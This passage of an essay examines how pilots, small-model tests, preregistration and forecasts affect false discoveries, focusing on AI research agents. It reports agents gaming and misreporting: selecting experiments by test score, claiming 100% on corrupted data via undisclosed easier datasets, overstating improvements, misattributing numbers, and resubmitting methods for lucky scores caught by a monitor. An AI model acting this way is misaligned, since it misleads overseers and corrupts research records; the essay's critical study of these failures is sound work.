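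A pilot can also lead researchers to drop a hypothesis too soon. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished conference papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents proposed hypotheses much like those the original researchers had started with, but dropped the most ambitious ones after small tests on hand-picked or synthetic data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents produced weak papers, which the original researchers rejected, and left more than half of their budget for language model calls unspent.

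The false discovery rate doesn't measure this kind of failure, and can even improve when it happens. If a pilot passes only 20% of true ideas and 5% of false ones, 12% of the lab's findings will be false instead of 36%. But the lab will make only 16 of a possible 100 true discoveries, compared with 80 if it had tested everything (own calculation).

### Small models as pilots

For large language models, the usual pilot is a smaller model. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the amount of text, so a model a tenth as large, trained on a tenth as much text, needs about a hundredth of the compute (own calculation). A lab can train a model of that size with many random seeds and still save money.

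More seeds don't help if the effect changes with model size. The optimizer comparisons found smaller speed-ups in larger models, and HybridNorm, which looked good at 1.2 billion parameters, failed to train at 3 billion. Testing at several sizes and extending the trend is better than assuming that a result at one size holds at others, but the trend can be wrong if the best settings also change with size.

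One recent result is more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, in models with a few billion parameters. For each behaviour, they applied a leading method to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and it still improved on the untrained model. These are small increases in size, though, and Chen and colleagues note that some failures may only appear when models work on tasks for days. Small, quick experiments can't screen methods for fixing such failures.

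If no large test follows, the small experiment is no longer a pilot but the main test of a claim about small models only.

### Theory, rival explanations and forecasts

A good theory raises the base rate because its predictions are true more often than guesses are. It can also make the test stricter. A useless method can beat the baseline half the time, but if a theory predicts the order in which five methods will finish, chance would produce that order only one time in 120 (own calculation). The same work then improves both the hypothesis and the test, as Stewart and Plotkin's model assumes. However, noise can scramble the order even when the theory is right, so a precise prediction needs more runs to reach the same power.

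Listing rival explanations mostly helps with claims about why something works. If two explanations predict the same result, finding that result can't favour either. If researchers treat it as support for one explanation when the other is true, they will get a false positive 100% of the time. The dispute over random rewards advanced when researchers tried newly written problems, where memorised answers could not help.

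Zeng and colleagues found that a rival explanation accounted for most of a large effect. On some benchmarks, systems that rewrite an agent's instructions had raised scores by 10 to 40 points, far too much to be noise. The researchers suspected that most of the gain came from one sentence, such as one telling the agent to use the only answer format that the scoring program accepted, rather than from the many useful lessons that the long new instructions seemed to contain. Adding just that sentence to the original instructions recovered a median of 90% of the gain. When they repaired the scoring, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

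Here, someone only had to read the instructions and run two extra comparisons. Some developers now build this step into automated systems. Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026), in *pAI/MSc*, describe a program that turns a researcher's hypothesis into a draft paper. It checks claims against competing explanations and requires an intervention experiment for any claim that one thing causes another. They also found that if the agents working on theory and those running experiments shared everything, both adopted the same framing and blind spots, so the program lets them exchange information only at set points. These are lessons from building the system, not measurements of how many errors it prevents.

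Writing down a forecast takes minutes and helps people interpret the result, though by itself it changes neither the hypothesis nor the test. In Colquhoun's example, a positive result is right only 14% of the time if the idea had a 1% chance of being true, and 87% of the time if it had a 30% chance (own calculations). A lab that records honest forecasts therefore knows which of its positive results to replicate first.

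Forecasts also show researchers where their own judgement is poor. Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve of their coauthors before running the agents. The median forecast gave a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Ten of the twelve correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. But of the eleven who answered another question, nine expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, and the agents solved nearly all of those on their own.

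Ranking AI-generated ideas is a form of forecasting, with the same limits on accuracy. Ranking them by novelty selects for novelty rather than predicted success. Chen and colleagues had two extra agents accept only methods that a language model judged sufficiently novel. In an independent test of behaviour, the winning method did much better than the usual one for power seeking but worse for sycophancy. The novelty judgements may also be unreliable. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that automated novelty checks often reached the right verdict for weak reasons and missed earlier work scattered across several papers.

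### Preregistration constrains the test

When researchers preregister a study, they publish their hypothesis, experiments and analysis before running anything. This prevents them from claiming they predicted an unexpected result, or quietly switching to the analysis that worked. In a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists that Bell and Kampman cite, 54% admitted to claiming they had predicted an unexpected result.

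None of this makes a hypothesis more likely to be true. In the earlier calculation with Ioannidis's formula, preregistration that removed all flexible analysis would lower the share of false results from 61% to 36%. The pilot described above would lower it to 37% alone and to 17% with preregistration (own calculations). Preregistration and the pilot fix different problems, so researchers who use one still have reason to use the other.

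Registered reports also remove the filter for positive results, because reviewers judge the question and the method before anyone runs the experiment. Reviewers still select hypotheses, but they look for questions worth answering, which may well be less likely to have a positive answer. By contrast, reviewers of the "Negative Results" papers that NeurIPS invited in 2026 already know the results.

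Bell and Kampman mention several workshops at major machine learning conferences, including NeurIPS, that accepted only preregistered work. Workshops like these attract people who already like preregistration, so even very good papers there wouldn't show what would happen if a conference required it of everyone.

Psychologists disagree about whether preregistration suits research that develops computational methods. Much of this work consists of trying settings to see what happens, and nobody can know the best learning rate in advance. Bell and Kampman suggest registering which settings the team will try and how it will choose among them. Another option is to explore freely first and preregister only the final test. The exploration can include a pilot, as long as the final test uses different data.

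Chen and colleagues' automated researchers use something close to preregistration. Before training a model, an agent must describe its method in a short paper without results. The system locks the text and publishes it unchanged once the method is scored, so the agent can't invent a new rationale afterwards. But the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each behaviour, and registering each one separately doesn't reduce the bias from reporting the best.

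### Are AI-generated hypotheses better, or only more numerous?

In Stewart and Plotkin's model, laboratories with effortless access to good hypotheses end up testing carelessly. AI systems may be the closest thing yet to such access. In the study by Chen and colleagues, an automated researcher cost about \$4 an hour for language model calls, while the human researchers earned \$150. But effortless access to good hypotheses also requires that a large share of them be true, which low cost doesn't guarantee.

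Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for the same benchmarks. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven behaviours for which people proposed ideas. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because only the agents could revise their ideas after seeing a score.

There were also about 150 AI methods for each behaviour, but only about four human ideas. If AI and human ideas all came from the same pool, the best AI method would still win on all seven behaviours 82% of the time. The agents' speed is no stronger evidence that their ideas were better. They passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, which is about 20 methods at an even pace over the 48 hours allowed. With equally good ideas, it should take about 15 methods (own calculations, treating the methods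 as independent). The result is therefore consistent with AI ideas being about as good as human ones and far more numerous.

In a more direct test of quality, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups did about equally well, perhaps partly because the starting point matters little when an agent can test many methods and see every score.

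Other evidence suggests that language models' ideas are at best about as good as researchers' ideas. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues came up with hypotheses similar to the researchers' own. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, reviewers preferred the language model's ideas when judging written proposals, but the advantage disappeared once researchers had carried out the ideas.

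Training might improve the research ideas that models propose. *Scientist World* (2026) trained a model to propose ideas and had the same AI system carry out those it proposed before, during and after training. The mean and median scores rose with each stage. The test covered only ten papers, with one idea per paper from each version of the model.

The base rate can also fall within a single project. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent worked on an image classifier, and four of its first six hypotheses succeeded, adding 5.7 points each on average. By the last phase, it was testing many hypotheses, but few succeeded, and those that did added almost nothing.

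More ideas with the same base rate would not raise the false discovery rate of first tests, but they could leave more positive results than other teams have time to check. Suppose that AI multiplies Colquhoun's 1,000 hypotheses by ten, while other teams still have time for only 125 replications. With 1,000 hypotheses, they could retest every positive result, and 3% of those that passed would be false. With 10,000, they could retest only a tenth, and 34% of the positive results that had not failed a retest would be false (own calculation).

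The comparison with Stewart and Plotkin's model has another weakness. In the model, laboratories become careless because careful tests slow them down. But AI agents also do much of the work of testing, and an agent can rerun a baseline overnight without taking any of a researcher's time. If agents speed up careful testing as well as the generation of ideas, the pressure towards carelessness might weaken. The extra runs still need computing power, though, and a lab under pressure to publish might use that power to test new ideas instead. To find out whether labs become more careful, someone would have to measure how carefully they test before and after they start using AI to generate hypotheses.

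### Error rates in automated research

Studies of AI agents find a lot of careless testing, but they can't show that easy access to ideas caused it. Some of it comes directly from how people designed the systems.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two programs that carry out research projects from idea to paper. Each program runs several experiments and picks one to develop or report. The researchers gave the programs sets of five finished experiments, then swapped the test scores so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never picked the worst experiment before the swap, but picked it 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory went from 1% to 10%. Both programs therefore chose partly by test score, which inflates the reported result in the same way as reporting the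 best of several seeds.

Luo and colleagues also gave the programs data with 20 or 30% of the test labels deliberately made wrong. Scores on such data shouldn't be much above 80 or 70%, respectively, yet The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. It had used only part of the data or made up an easier dataset, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this. The programs dated from 2025 and ran on older language models.

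Newer agents also overrate their results. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared what agents concluded from their experiments with the logged results on two benchmarks, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible and a set of chip design problems. When an agent said that an experiment had improved on its best result so far, it was wrong 84% of the time in the training contest and 71% of the time in chip design.

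In the training contest, the agents' judgements were informative, since only 1% of the experiments they called failures were real improvements. In chip design, the agent's judgements were nearly useless, since experiments on which it gave no verdict succeeded 31% of the time, slightly more often than those it called improvements. The base rate of success in chip design was fairly high, so better hypotheses were not the most urgent need.

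Agents then act on these mistakes. In the training contest, 60% of follow-up experiments built on an improvement that wasn't real. An agent can build on a false positive within an hour, while a human field may take years to do so.

Errors also enter when agents write up their results. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied papers by nine agents on 15 open research problems. An AI judge had passed only 21 of the 135 papers for integrity, though that figure depends on the judge. In a sample of 30 papers, a second judge passed twice as many as the first. When the researchers traced numbers by hand, about four in five of the unsupported ones were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. Checking only that a number appears somewhere in the files would therefore miss most of these errors.

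Not every study finds inflated claims. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating by their agents. The agents gave up attractive claims in favour of negative results, although their evidence for those results was also weak.

The methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found also held up well. For all ten behaviours, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, which would happen by luck about one time in a thousand (own calculation). The untrained model is a weak baseline, so this result shows that the methods work but not that they beat standard safety training. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its behaviour.

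Much of this is probably due to the testing. The agents could not see the test data, a separate program scored the results, and a monitor checked the code before each run. By contrast, starting from an experienced researcher's idea made no measurable difference.

One advantage of automated research over ordinary research is that agents leave a complete record. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to find four kinds of flaw in AI-written papers. With only the paper, it was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. It still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound papers, so if one paper in ten had a given flaw, about 78% of its flags would be wrong (own calculation). The model could therefore help people decide which papers to read closely, but it is not accurate enough to decide which to reject.

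The logs also record how many things the agent tried, which published papers usually leave out. If a paper reports the best of 150 methods, a reader who knows that number can apply the standard correction and demand a p-value below 0.03% instead of 5% (own calculation). Luo and colleagues recommend that conferences require the logs and code with every AI-generated paper.
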